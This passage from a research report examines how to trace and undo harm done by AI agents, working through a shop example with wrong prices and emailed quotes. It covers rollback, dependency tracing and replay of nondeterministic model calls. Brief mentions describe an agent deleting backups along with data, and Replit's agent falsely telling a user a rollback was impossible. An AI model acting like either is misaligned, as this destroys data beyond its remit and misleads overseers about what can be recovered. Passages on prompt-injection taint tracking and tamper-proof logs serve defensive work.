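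*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that runs an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and logs the agent's calls to outside services. When the runtime takes a snapshot of the sandbox's files and running programs, it also records its current position in the log. To roll back, it applies a compensating action for each call logged since the snapshot, in reverse order, and then restores the sandbox.

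Planarian prepares those compensating actions by intercepting each call. The prototype, which supports databases, turns one command into three that succeed or fail together. The first saves the rows the agent is about to change, the second makes the change, and the third records the affected rows. Planarian can then restore changed or deleted rows and remove added ones. It rejects any call it cannot make reversible.

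Planarian adds little to an agent's running time because it copies only what has changed since the last snapshot and does much of the copying while the agent waits for the model. When Guo and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs with a snapshot after every tool call, Planarian added 1 percent to the time for nine system administration tasks, compared with 20 percent for a method that made full copies. It added 3 percent for 50 database tasks, including the rollback of both sandbox and database. Planarian can also help an agent do better by letting it return to an earlier point and try something else. An agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high with it, though only 1.4 times as high in the other two games.

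No one else wrote to the database during these tests. Guo and colleagues assume that other users do not change the part of the service that the agent uses, which is not true in the shop. If Ana changed the price from $12 to $15, her edit is not in Planarian's log, and a rollback would overwrite it with $10 without warning.

Across the whole shop, a rollback to Monday morning would reverse all 40 of the agent's updates, right and wrong, and erase Ana's correction. Her descriptions would survive if Planarian restored only the prices. If it restored entire rows, as Guo and colleagues' account suggests, it would erase her descriptions too, because each one is in the same row as the product's price. Ben's bundle would remain, with its wrong total, because the agent never touched it.

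Planarian would also have blocked the second agent's three emails, because they can't be reversed. Blocking them would have confined the damage and been good for the customers, but sending quotes is that agent's job, so the shop would need a person to send them or would have to exempt email from the rule. Commercial products have the same limit. The security company Rubrik sells a feature that rewinds files, databases and code after an agent's mistake, but its head of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

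### Undoing one action from the middle

The table compares the main systems.

| System | What it saves | Unit of undo | Outside services | Other writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEx | An undo command for each action, or a Git version or open transaction | One action or a group | Calls a paired undo where one exists; otherwise limits access | Can keep working with undo commands; may have to wait for a transaction |
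| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, and the conversation | Everything since a chosen prompt | No undo | Ignores their edits, except in files that it also changed |
| OpenDev | A log of file operations, and a Git snapshot at each step | Logged operations, or everything since a snapshot | No undo | Snapshots include their changes to the same files |
| STRATUS | The earlier state of each cloud resource it changes | One failed repair, up to 20 commands | Refuses actions that have no undo | Allows one writing agent at a time |
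| AgentRewind | Workspace files and the agent's context at each model call | Everything since a chosen model call | No undo | Reverts their later changes to the workspace |
| Planarian | Sandbox files and programs, and a compensating action for each service call | Everything since a chosen snapshot | Compensates in reverse order; rejects calls it cannot reverse | Assumes that there are none |

Most of these systems undo a whole stretch of recent history because that is easier than undoing a single earlier action. If the runtime reverses the latest action first, each undo starts from the state its action left. Undoing only an earlier action changes something that later actions may already have used or overwritten, as with Ana's $15 price.

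GoEx's undo commands can reverse an old action without touching later ones, although Patil and colleagues do not discuss what happens to later work that relied on it. *NaSh* (2025) sets out a design for a shell, the program in which users type commands, that accepts plain-language requests and has a language model write the commands. The design goes further than GoEx for files. For each command, NaSh separately saves the old contents of the files that the command changes. A user can undo one command without undoing later ones, and can restore some of the files it changed while leaving the rest as they are.

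If each of the shop's products were a separate file, this would be an improvement on rollback. Somebody could restore the 12 wrong products and keep the 28 right ones, though Ana would probably lose any changes she had since made to those 12. Ben's bundle would survive in its own file, but its total would still be wrong. The saved contents show what each command overwrote, but not that Ben later used one of those prices to calculate the total.

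## Recording what an agent did and what depended on it

A repair needs a record of what each action read as well as what it changed. Retro could collect both because programs on a Linux machine must go through the kernel to open any file. It assumes that this record is complete, that whoever caused the harm cannot tamper with it, and that software can recognise which later actions the harm did not affect. These assumptions are in doubt for an AI agent, because its decisions happen inside a language model, where software can record only the input and output text.

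In an action history graph for an agent, the actions would be model calls and tool calls. The objects would be what those calls read and write: prompts, tool results, files, database rows and memory entries (notes the runtime saves in one session and loads in another). Each action's record needs to hold at least the following.

- A model call's complete input and exact output. If an item is missing from the recorded input, nobody can correct it or rule it out as a cause.
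- The model's name and version. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, which presents a system for recording agent runs as evidence for auditors, points out that a model's weights can change without notice.
- A tool call's arguments and result.
- The identity behind the action, meaning the agent, the session and the credentials. If the shop's staff and agents share one database account, the database's own log cannot separate their changes.
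- For any action that changes something, the state before the change. Without the old price, a repair has nothing to return to.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, proposes that each stored item also have a field linking it to the decisions and outside effects it influenced. An operator who finds a bad item could then go straight to its consequences.

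### The shop's week as a graph

If the shop had kept such records, its graph would contain these actions. It would link each object to the actions that read it, and each action to the objects it wrote.

| Action | Read | Wrote | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: first agent's file call | The supplier's spreadsheet | Its text, into the agent's context | Runtime |
| Monday: first agent's model call | The whole context | A command setting 40 prices, 12 of them wrong | Runtime |
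| Monday: update call | The command | 40 prices | Runtime and database |
| Ana's editing | Product pages on her screen | 5 descriptions | Database, for the writing only |
| Ben's bundle | Two prices on his screen | The bundle and its total | Database, for the writing only |
| Nightly script | All the prices | The price list | Database and file system |
| Wednesday: second agent's lookups | Prices, some of them wrong | Their text, into that agent's context | Runtime and database |
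| Wednesday: second agent's model calls | The whole context | The text of 3 quotes | Runtime |
| Wednesday: send calls | The text of the quotes | 3 emails in customers' inboxes | Runtime |
| Wednesday: Ana's correction | One wrong price on her screen | A new price | Database, for the writing only |

The spreadsheet was right and the file call copied it correctly, so the root action is Monday's model call, which took figures from the wrong column. That call led to the update command, which wrote the 12 wrong prices. The second agent's lookups brought wrong prices into its context, and its model calls and send calls then produced the 3 emails to customers. The nightly list also depends on the wrong prices. The record should link Ben's bundle to the prices too, but nothing recorded which ones he used.

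Monday's model call also produced the 28 correct prices, so following the links marks those as affected too. This does little damage if the repair writes the same 28 figures again. But a mark means only that the root action may have contributed to a result, so a person or program still has to check whether that result is wrong.

Recording the right links is harder than following them, which takes little time even in a very large graph. Seyedkazemi Ardebili built a graph with 10 million links and searched for everything within five steps of a given item. Ninety-nine percent of the searches finished within 45.5 milliseconds.

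### Everything in the context may have mattered

A model call reads its whole context, and any item in it may have influenced any part of the output. Suppose that on Wednesday the second agent answered 30 customers in one session, and the first wrong price came up with the sixth customer. From then on, the wrong price was in the context of every model call. Following the links therefore marks all 25 emails from the sixth customer onward as possibly affected, although only 3 quoted a wrong price. If the agent saved a memory entry at the end of the session, following the links also marks every later session that loaded the entry.

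Retro avoided this kind of spread by skipping actions whose inputs had not changed. Here, correcting one price changes the input of all 25 model calls, so none could be skipped.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 as the number of dependency links in a run of *n* steps in the worst case, where each step depends on every earlier one. A 90-step session would then have 4,005 links, and the graph would contain no information beyond the session's length.

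Zhao grades each link by the evidence for it. An observed link comes from an access in the log, such as an edit to a named file. A declared link comes from extra logging that a developer has added, and an inferred link rests on an assumption, such as that every step used all earlier steps. Zhao recovered the observed links from six public collections of agent runs, covering database work, coding and web browsing. In a typical run, observed links amounted to between 0.1 and 1.8 percent of the worst-case number, depending on the collection.

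That is a great improvement if the rule for drawing the links picks the right ones. For one of the database collections, Zhao linked every significant write to all earlier reads, because the log does not show which read the write used. In the shop, this rule would link the last email to every lookup of the day. For another collection, Zhao linked each step to the most recent earlier step that had produced an identifier it used. This rule would work well for the shop if each quote included a product code, because it would link the quote to the lookup that returned that code. Even then, Zhao warns, an observed link shows that two steps touched the same thing but does not prove that one relied on the other.

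Nobody yet knows how often such links are right. Zhao knows of no large collection of agent runs labelled with what each step actually relied on. *AgentTrails* (2026), which presents software for rebuilding dependency graphs from ordinary chronological logs, also describes this lack of ground truth as an open problem.

Zhao tested the graphs indirectly, by using them to predict which runs had failed. The test compared them with counterfeit graphs in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the genuine graphs did not predict failure reliably better than the counterfeits in any of the six collections. The test was narrow, since it used only four summary measures of each graph, and two of those are always the same for a genuine graph and its counterfeit. The test found no support for the links leading to the right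 earlier steps, which a repair depends on entirely, but it did not show that the links are wrong.

### Narrowing the links

Security researchers have worked on this problem because they want to know whether an attacker's text has influenced an agent's actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the area, describes a shift from relying only on prompts or filters to tracking where information came from and where it went. The tools are also useful for repair, but while a security check that flags too much may block some harmless actions, a repair that flags too much reruns or throws away good work. A repair that flags too little leaves the damage in place.

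*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that separately links each argument of a tool call to the prompt or earlier call that supplied its value. In the shop, each price in an email would then lead back to one lookup, and the 22 emails without a wrong price would drop off the list. If Agent-Sentry can't find an argument's source, it labels the source unknown and treats it as hostile. This default is sensible for stopping attacks, but in a repair it would put every email with an untraced value back on the list.

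Tracing a value is hard once a model has reworded it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after the run. It looks for a unique marker planted in the source text, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning. For long documents, it repeats the comparison on short passages, because comparing a whole web page at once can miss one relevant paragraph.

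These comparisons work better for prose than for arithmetic. The test for shared wording finds the longest sequence of symbols that appears in the same order in both texts, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. Suppose a customer wants three of a product wrongly priced at $19.99, so the quote gives a total of $59.97. Compared character by character, 19.99 and 59.97 share the sequence "9.9", which is three of the five characters, for a score of 0.6. An unrelated price of $49.95 gets the same score. Ben's total has the same problem, since adding two prices leaves neither of them in the result.

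Sometimes an item influences an action without leaving any text in it. For example, the second agent might send every quote above a certain amount to a manager, so a wrong price can change who receives the email. To detect such influence, NeuroTaint replaces one item in the context with a neutral placeholder and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, it reports an influence.

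This test can miss a real influence if the same information appears twice. If the wrong price was in both a lookup result and a copy of Tuesday's price list, removing either one leaves the other, so both look irrelevant. The verdict is also a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, and Cai and colleagues say its confidence score is not a calibrated probability. To make a repair, the shop would also need to know what the agent would have written with the right price, but a placeholder shows only what it might have done with no price.

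Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint, which detects when information from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sensitive action, on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained such a flow. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, so it missed about 13 flows and raised about 16 false alarms. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides, an earlier system that labels data and reports a flow wherever a path connects source and action. The researchers built the scenarios themselves because they knew of no existing benchmark. The scenarios concern attacks, so the results may not carry over to ordinary mistakes such as misreading a column, which leave no suspicious instruction to detect.

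A system can limit what each model call can read instead of guessing what influenced it. The second agent could follow a plan like this one.

```
for each enquiry:
    price = look_up(product)
    email = write_quote(customer, product, price)
    send(email)
```

Only `write_quote` calls the model, and the runtime gives it only three inputs. A wrong price can now affect only the emails that used it. Retro's check also works again, because changing the price leaves the other calls' inputs the same. A plan would also have helped on Monday. If it had named a spreadsheet column and left ordinary code to copy the figures, the log would have contained the wrong column's name, and the repair could have started by correcting that name.

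This works only if the runtime enforces the limits. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a looser form of declaration, in which the agent's log lists identifiers for the memories and observations behind each step. That approach requires a specially instrumented agent, and the model may still have used something in its context that the log does not list. The paper acknowledges that missing links let damage go untraced and that false links cause a repair to discard good work.

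Plans also take away some of what makes agents useful. If a customer replies with an unexpected question, a model has to read the reply and choose what to do next, and everything after that depends on its choice. The method suits repetitive jobs such as sending quotes much better than open-ended ones such as finding out why a program crashes.

### What never reaches the record

Even perfect links between recorded actions would leave out whatever the runtime did not record, which is a common problem with shell commands. The runtime can log a command and the text it printed, but if the command starts a script that changes hundreds of files, the log will contain none of those changes. Recording at the level of the operating system, as Retro does, captures them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites AgentSight, which does this for agents but runs only on Linux. An operating-system record shows which files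 a process opened but not which paragraph of a prompt led the model to open them, so a repair would need both records and a way to match them.

Other actions bypass the runtime. An agent might write a script that calls a supplier's service directly every Friday, long after the agent's session has ended. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric on ten scenarios and found that it recorded every expected model call and every expected call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. But its records covered on average 65 percent of the evidence that each scenario should have produced, because NovaFabric does not yet capture some kinds of event.

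People leave even less evidence of which data they used. Ana and Ben both opened product pages with wrong prices. Ana ignored the prices and rewrote the descriptions, while Ben added two of the prices together to price a bundle. The shop's web server may have logged both visits, but the entries would look alike. If the repair counts every page view as a dependency, it marks Ana's descriptions as well as Ben's bundle, and if it ignores page views, it misses the bundle. In a small shop, somebody can ask Ben. That won't work for a price list that hundreds of employees read, or for a price that somebody quoted over the phone.

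The record must also be protected from the agent. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that ordinary logging tools store records in databases where an administrator can alter or delete them without detection. An agent with the same credentials could do so by accident, much as PocketOS's agent deleted the backups along with the data. NovaFabric adds a digital signature and a trusted timestamp to each run's record and stores it in an append-only log. In tests, its verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried.

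Anyone who holds the seal's signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect, so the key has to be kept where the agent can't reach it. The seal also can't restore a deleted record, so the shop would need a second copy elsewhere. The agent's own account of its actions can't replace the seal or the copy, as Lemkin found when Replit's agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible.

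Keeping complete inputs is risky because they contain whatever the agent handled, including customers' details and passwords. Zhao advises operators to record as little sensitive data as they can and to restrict access to it. NovaFabric removes credentials before sealing a record, and in one test it removed all 14 kinds that Seyedkazemi Ardebili had planted while leaving 9 harmless lookalikes alone. Removing a password does little to hinder a repair, but if a customer's name and order were removed, the record wouldn't show why the agent wrote what it did.

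### How rare the machinery is

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offer any form of rollback. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone bad, or what resources it required. The researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so where they looked does not fully explain the low count.

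The exact number is less certain than the imbalance. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, at least one of the two classifiers marked 19 as offering rollback, but both marked only 11. The 27 also combine three abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The shop would need all three, and Ding and colleagues believe the last is rarer than the total suggests.

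*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of malicious attacks on agents, found a similar imbalance. Of the 452 safeguards it identified in 98 sources, 247 aim to prevent an attack, 141 to detect it and 48 to contain it. Only 14 are corrective and 2 are for recovery.

The figure of 2 covers only what the review calls "recovery", which means measures such as logging, revoking access and notifying the people affected. The review classes cleaning up an agent's memory or returning a software component to an earlier version as corrective. Together, the two categories contain 16 of the 452 safeguards, or 3.5 percent. The boundaries between categories are uncertain, since two people working independently agreed on the category for only 69 percent of the safeguards they compared. The review also excludes ordinary model errors, so it would not have counted a tool designed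 only for mistakes like the shop's.

Some tools now use dependency records to undo actions. The University of Southern California's open-source project *auditable*, which builds on Zhao's graph, records what each decision relied on and can test the decision again later. In its main example, an agent approves a payment of $2,083.20 because the budget covers it. Six days later the budget has fallen below that amount, so the software reconsiders the decision and reverses the payment. The reversal takes place in a stand-in ledger built for demonstrations and tests, so a company would have to connect a real payment system to recover any money.

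## What replay can mean when model outputs do not repeat

A good record could show the shop that the second agent wrote 25 emails after it first saw a wrong price. It would not contain the emails the agent would have written if the price had been right. Retro reruns the affected steps, but a language model often gives a different output for the same input, even when its operators remove all deliberate randomness.

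### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

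In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

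Rounding can make a model give different outputs for the same input. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the additions, which can change their order. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the small differences spread through the model's layers and can eventually change a token, after which the model continues from a different text.

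Outputs rarely differ at any one token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions requested from OpenAI with fixed settings diverged at only a few positions. Hardware and number formats also affect repeatability. In tests of four small models on two and four chips, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results at least four times as unstable in a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits as in one that keeps more. These differences have many chances to matter in an agent's session, which may run to many thousands of tokens and feeds every output back into the context.

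Some services accept a seed, a number that makes the software's random choices repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls only those choices, not the rounding. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports that a connection failed partway through one of its 192 runs. The repeat used the same model, prompt and seeds but differed from the part the original run had completed. The study kept the whole new run instead of attaching its ending to the original beginning. Repairing an agent's session requires that kind of join, because it keeps the steps before the damage and produces new ones after it.

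Engineers can remove the variation if they control the server. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the batch size no longer affects it, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds with the new arithmetic instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this method to SGLang, a program for running models on servers. A local model that handles one request at a time can also repeat its output exactly with a fixed seed, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

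A shop that calls a provider's model over the internet has no such control, and the provider may also replace the model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment, and NovaFabric does not guarantee that it can reproduce a remote model's output exactly.

### Replay, re-execution and regeneration

People use the word "replay" for operations that give a repair quite different things.

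| Operation | What happens | Result | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded replay | The runtime returns a stored output without calling the model or tool | Identical to the original | Monday's file call, which copied the spreadsheet correctly |
| Re-execution | Ordinary code runs again on corrected input | One answer, if the code does not depend on the time, on chance or on hidden data | The nightly price list |
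| Regeneration | The runtime calls the model again on corrected input | A new answer, which may differ from one call to the next | The 3 quotes |

An agent's run can be replayed exactly, even when model outputs vary, by reusing the recorded responses. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime that writes every event to an append-only log and works out the current state from it. ActiveGraph stores each model response under a hash (a short fingerprint) of the complete request, which covers the messages, the model's name, the available tools and the required output format. To replay a run, it can rerun the agent's ordinary code and answer each request from the log if the hash matches. In its bundled example, which researches three companies, a run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeated runs from stored responses produce identical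 logs.

The ordinary code has to be repeatable for this to work, so developers must not let it read the clock or generate random numbers directly. A strict mode compares the replay with the log event by event and stops at the first difference. A permissive mode makes a fresh model call when somebody has edited a prompt, which is closer to what a repair needs. ActiveGraph can also fork a run by copying the log up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. If a run has 200 steps and the change comes at step 150, the earlier steps need no new model calls.

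### Seven claims in one word

Three months later, Nakajima (2026) narrowed these claims in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* and separated seven things people may mean when they say a log replays. The table applies each meaning to the second agent's session on Wednesday.

| Claim | What has to match | Wednesday's session |
|---|---|---|
| Byte | The stored file | Not one character of the log has changed |
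| Trace | The events and their order | The log has the same lookups, model calls and emails in the same order |
| Projection | The state that software works out from the log | The rebuilt list of quotes is the same |
| Path | The sequence of model calls, tool calls and actions | The agent again looks up the same products and sends its emails in the same order |
| Decision | The conclusion | Each customer gets the same offer, perhaps in other words |
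| Execution | The code runs again on stored results alone | The session's code finishes without calling the model or sending an email |
| Environment | The outside world and the log's account of it | The customers' inboxes contain exactly the emails in the log |

A system can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. An agent may make the same offer after different lookups, and an exact copy of the log does not show what is in the inboxes today. A repair depends most on the claim about decisions, since the 22 customers who received correct prices should keep the same offers and the other 3 should not. Nakajima's tests do not cover that claim because what counts as the same decision depends on the task.

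The tests do cover where it is safe to cut a log and continue from the cut. Nakajima examined 317,296 possible cuts in 5,540 public logs of simulated players. Software could rebuild the state at every cut. At 36,251 cuts, or 11 percent, continuing was unsafe because the log contained a request to the model but not its response. At another 120,969, continuing was safe only if the runtime served the stored responses instead of repeating the calls. The remaining 160,076 all came before the run's first recorded external call.

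These logs came from Nakajima's own software, ActiveGraph, and none of their 121 forks had inherited an outside call. One separate test forked a run after such a call and reused the stored result instead of repeating the call, but it used an offline stand-in for the model. Like a rollback, a fork does not remove emails already sent to customers.

Nakajima also shows that ordinary code can give different results if several components react to the same events. In one counterexample, one component sends a left signal and another sends a right signal. A third reacts to the left signal by recording whether the right one has already arrived. It records 0 or 1 depending on which signal the runtime handles first, although no two components write to the same place. The problem doesn't show up if the runtime always uses the same queue, but it could appear during a repair that skips some steps and so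 changes the order of the rest.

### Running one step live

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that mixes stored and live steps. Developers mark the points where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route, and Chronicle saves the input and output each time the agent reaches one. In cut-point replay, a developer chooses some points to run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the saved outputs for the rest.

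In one Chronicle test case, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares instead orders the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool. Chronicle then reuses the model's stored order, runs the new tool live and checks that the limit blocks the sale. Replaying every step from the record would not test the limit, because it would return the old tool's stored result whether or not the new tool had a limit.

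Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents. In every case, the tests failed on the faulty tools and passed on the corrected ones. The researchers also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the tests detected 51. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through, and most made no difference on the one input in each recording. But the researchers wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and simulated the model, so the results are weak evidence of how the tests would perform with a live model.

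Chronicle would help the shop prevent a repeat of Monday's mistake. Someone could add a check that rejects prices from the wrong column, replay the first agent's stored command, and see whether the check stops it. But the stored command contains the wrong prices, so it can't supply the right ones.

### A stored answer fits only its own question

A repair changes the inputs of later steps, but their stored outputs were produced from the old inputs. For example, if the repair corrects the price that the second agent looked up for the sixth customer, the stored output of the model call that followed is still an email quoting the wrong price. Reusing that output would bring back the error.

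Whether replay software notices a changed request depends on how it looks up its records. Chronicle, as Chawla and Koul describe it, returns the third stored output for the third call of a given name. Because the number of calls has not changed, it would return the wrong email. ActiveGraph looks for the hash of the whole request, finds no match and can make a fresh call. Stored tool results may also have no match when an agent takes a new route. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark that answers agents' tool calls from recordings, returns an error for any call without a close enough match.

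The affected steps therefore need fresh model calls. Each step has a recorded input *x*, a recorded output *y*, and an input *x*′ after the repair. Ordinary code has a single corrected output for *x*′, whereas a model's corrected output is a draw from a probability distribution.

```
ordinary code:   y′ = f(x′)
model call:      y′ ~ p( · | x′)
```

The record contains one sampled output, *y*, for input *x*. It has no output for the corrected input *x*′, so the model has to generate a new email from the corrected price. We cannot get that email by editing the old one, because the record does not show what else the model would have written differently.

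Retro's ideal repaired state was a single state. If a repair has to regenerate *m* model calls, the ideal becomes a distribution over final states. The probability of ending in state *s* is

```
P(s) = the sum, over every series of outputs y′₁, …, y′ₘ
       that leads to state s, of
       p(y′₁ | x′₁) × p(y′₂ | x′₂) × … × p(y′ₘ | x′ₘ)
```

where each corrected input *x*′ may include the outputs that came before it. Ordinary code that runs between the calls determines which state each series leads to. If the operator controls the server and makes the model fully repeatable, *p* gives all its weight to one output at each step and *P* to one state. Retro's definition then works again, and running the model once is enough to find the state.

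With a hosted model, even a small chance of a different output at each step compounds over a replay. If each of 20 affected steps independently produces the same output 95 percent of the time, all 20 will match in about 36 percent of reruns (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step, all 20 will match in about 82 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent. A different output at one step changes the next step's input.

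In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much results vary when failed tasks are rerun without any correction. They collected 536 failed runs in which groups of agents worked on web tasks, and repeated each task three times with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model at temperature 0. A repeat reproduced the original failure 68 percent of the time, and all three repeats did so for 41 percent of the failures. If every failure had the same 68 percent chance of recurring, all three repeats would reproduce it only 31 percent of the time, so some failures must be much more repeatable than others.

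The researchers then used their tool, SymTrace, to hold the early part of each run fixed. It returns stored results up to a chosen step, checking the position and content of every request against the record, and then lets the agents continue live. The original failure recurred in 81 percent of these replays, and in 52 percent of cases it recurred in all three. In about a fifth of the replays, the failure changed or disappeared although nobody had fixed anything. A regenerated run may therefore succeed partly by luck, which complicates any experiment that tries to measure repair.

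### Settling for an acceptable state

The shop needs its customers to have correct and sensible quotes. Thousands of different wordings would do, so a repair does not have to reproduce the emails that the agent would have written. In the notation above, let *A* be the set of acceptable states. A repair then needs *P(A)*, the total probability of the states in *A*, to be close to 1, however thinly that probability is spread among them.

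The strength of this objection depends on the quote. If the sixth customer only asked the price of three units of one product, ordinary code can check that the new email has the right customer, product and total, and the shop can ignore the wording. Variation in the model's outputs is not a problem here, because the shop can set its standard in advance and test every output against it.

Suppose another customer asked the agent to recommend one of two products, and the agent chose the one that looked cheaper because its price was wrong. With the right price, a regenerated email might recommend the other product, or the same one for a different reason. Either version could quote the prices correctly, so a price check would accept both. Somebody at the shop would have to decide whether the recommendation was good, unless the shop already had a rule for it.

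The last of the three quotes might have included an optional 10 percent discount that the shop lets the agent offer, and a regenerated quote might leave it out. Both quotes follow the rules, but the customer already has the original and may have accepted it. A quote that is acceptable for a new customer could be unacceptable for this one, so the set *A* has to take account of what the agent has already promised.

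The objection therefore holds well where somebody can write down a test, but it leaves choices open elsewhere. It also gives the shop a reason to regenerate fewer emails. Retro's rule would rerun all 25 model calls, although 22 of the emails were fine. If one regenerated email in a hundred contained a mistake, replacing those 22 would introduce at least one mistake about a fifth of the time. A better rule for these emails would be to compare the prices they quote with the corrected prices and keep every email that still agrees.

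### When a regenerated run can stop

In the typesetting example, Retro's rerun soon matched the original run again, so the rest of the recorded work could be kept. An agent's rerun rarely does this. If the new email to the sixth customer differs from the old one by a single word, that word is in the context of every later model call in the session. The inputs never match the original ones again, although the difference may have no practical importance.

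The repair software could compare something less exact than the whole input, such as the agent's next tool call, the arguments of that call, or the resulting database state. If these match the record, the software could treat the run as having rejoined the recorded one and keep the remaining stored steps. How often runs match depends heavily on what is compared. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on two sets of invented financial tasks. In the set summarised below, an agent investigated a data problem and then decided to fix it, escalate it or quarantine the data. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which all of a model's runs agreed.

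| Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 94 | 76 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

These figures depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that a model that makes one decision 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent would be unanimous in 73 percent of cases with three runs but only 43 percent with eight. The Claude models are also several versions old. Even so, a test that required the same tools in the same order would seldom have let Sonnet's runs rejoin, while a test that required only the same decision usually would have.

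The looser test can miss important differences between runs. In one case with a negative trade price, Sonnet decided on quarantine in all three runs, but it called the tool that escalates the problem to a person only in the first. A repair that compared only decisions would have treated the three runs as equivalent. The recording software also entered "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the output, so some of the apparent agreement may come from that default.

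Comparing tools alone has the opposite weakness, because runs can use the same tools and still reach different decisions. In the other set of tasks, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order in 92 percent of cases but reached the same decision every time in only 86 percent. The logs did not consistently keep the arguments and results of the calls, so Khatchadourian could not measure how often those agreed. For the second agent, the arguments matter most, because it calls the same email tool whether the price is right or wrong.

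Final states are also hard to compare because running the same code again can produce different results. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps in which agents act by writing code. They ran the agents' recorded code again without calling a model, so any difference came from re-executing the code. Only 42 runs matched the original in their printed output, their database changes and the benchmark's verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

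Most of the gap was harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match, the printed output differed only because login tokens had different expiry times. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed output and compared the database changes and verdict, the totals were 66 and 70, with one run unresolved in both. The remaining gap of four came from real differences in the phone app's data, though all four runs matched the original printed output and verdict.

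Identical data did not guarantee identical behavior in later steps. For one run, both methods of re-execution passed every check and left the same rows in the databases. Liu and Lu then sent each copy the same request for a password reset code. The visible responses were identical, but the apps stored different codes because their random-number generators were at different points. Either code would have worked.

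A second test on the same run had a more serious result. Repeated logins had produced 20 different tokens in one copy and the same token every time in the other. The researchers' program logged out of the current session and then used the token from the first login. The first copy accepted the token and let the program add a playlist. The second copy rejected it, because logging out had cancelled its only token. The shop's agents also have this kind of hidden state. A repaired session could leave the product table correct while the agent's saved memory still contained the old price, which the next session would load.

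## Deciding which agent actions count as bad

Retro can start a repair only after an administrator has named the action to remove. After a break-in, the administrator at least knows what to look for, because the intruder wasn't allowed on the machine and hardly anything he did there is worth keeping. The shop's agent, however, was allowed to use the database. It used credentials the shop had given it, did a job somebody had asked for, and got 28 of 40 prices right. All 40 writes look alike in the database's log, so somebody has to decide what would make an action bad before anyone can look for the root action.

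### Four standards

An action can be bad in at least four senses, and people often switch between them without noticing.

- The rule standard: the action broke a permission or an instruction that applied at the time.
- The planted-text standard: the agent acted on instructions that an attacker had hidden in something it read. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.
- The result standard: the action left something wrong, even if the agent broke no rule.
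- The rejection standard: the user would refuse the action on seeing it.

The shop has to choose between the rule, result and rejection standards. An administrator dealing with an intruder like Eve rarely does, because such an intruder fails all three at once.

| Standard | Monday's update as it happened | How a different story would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
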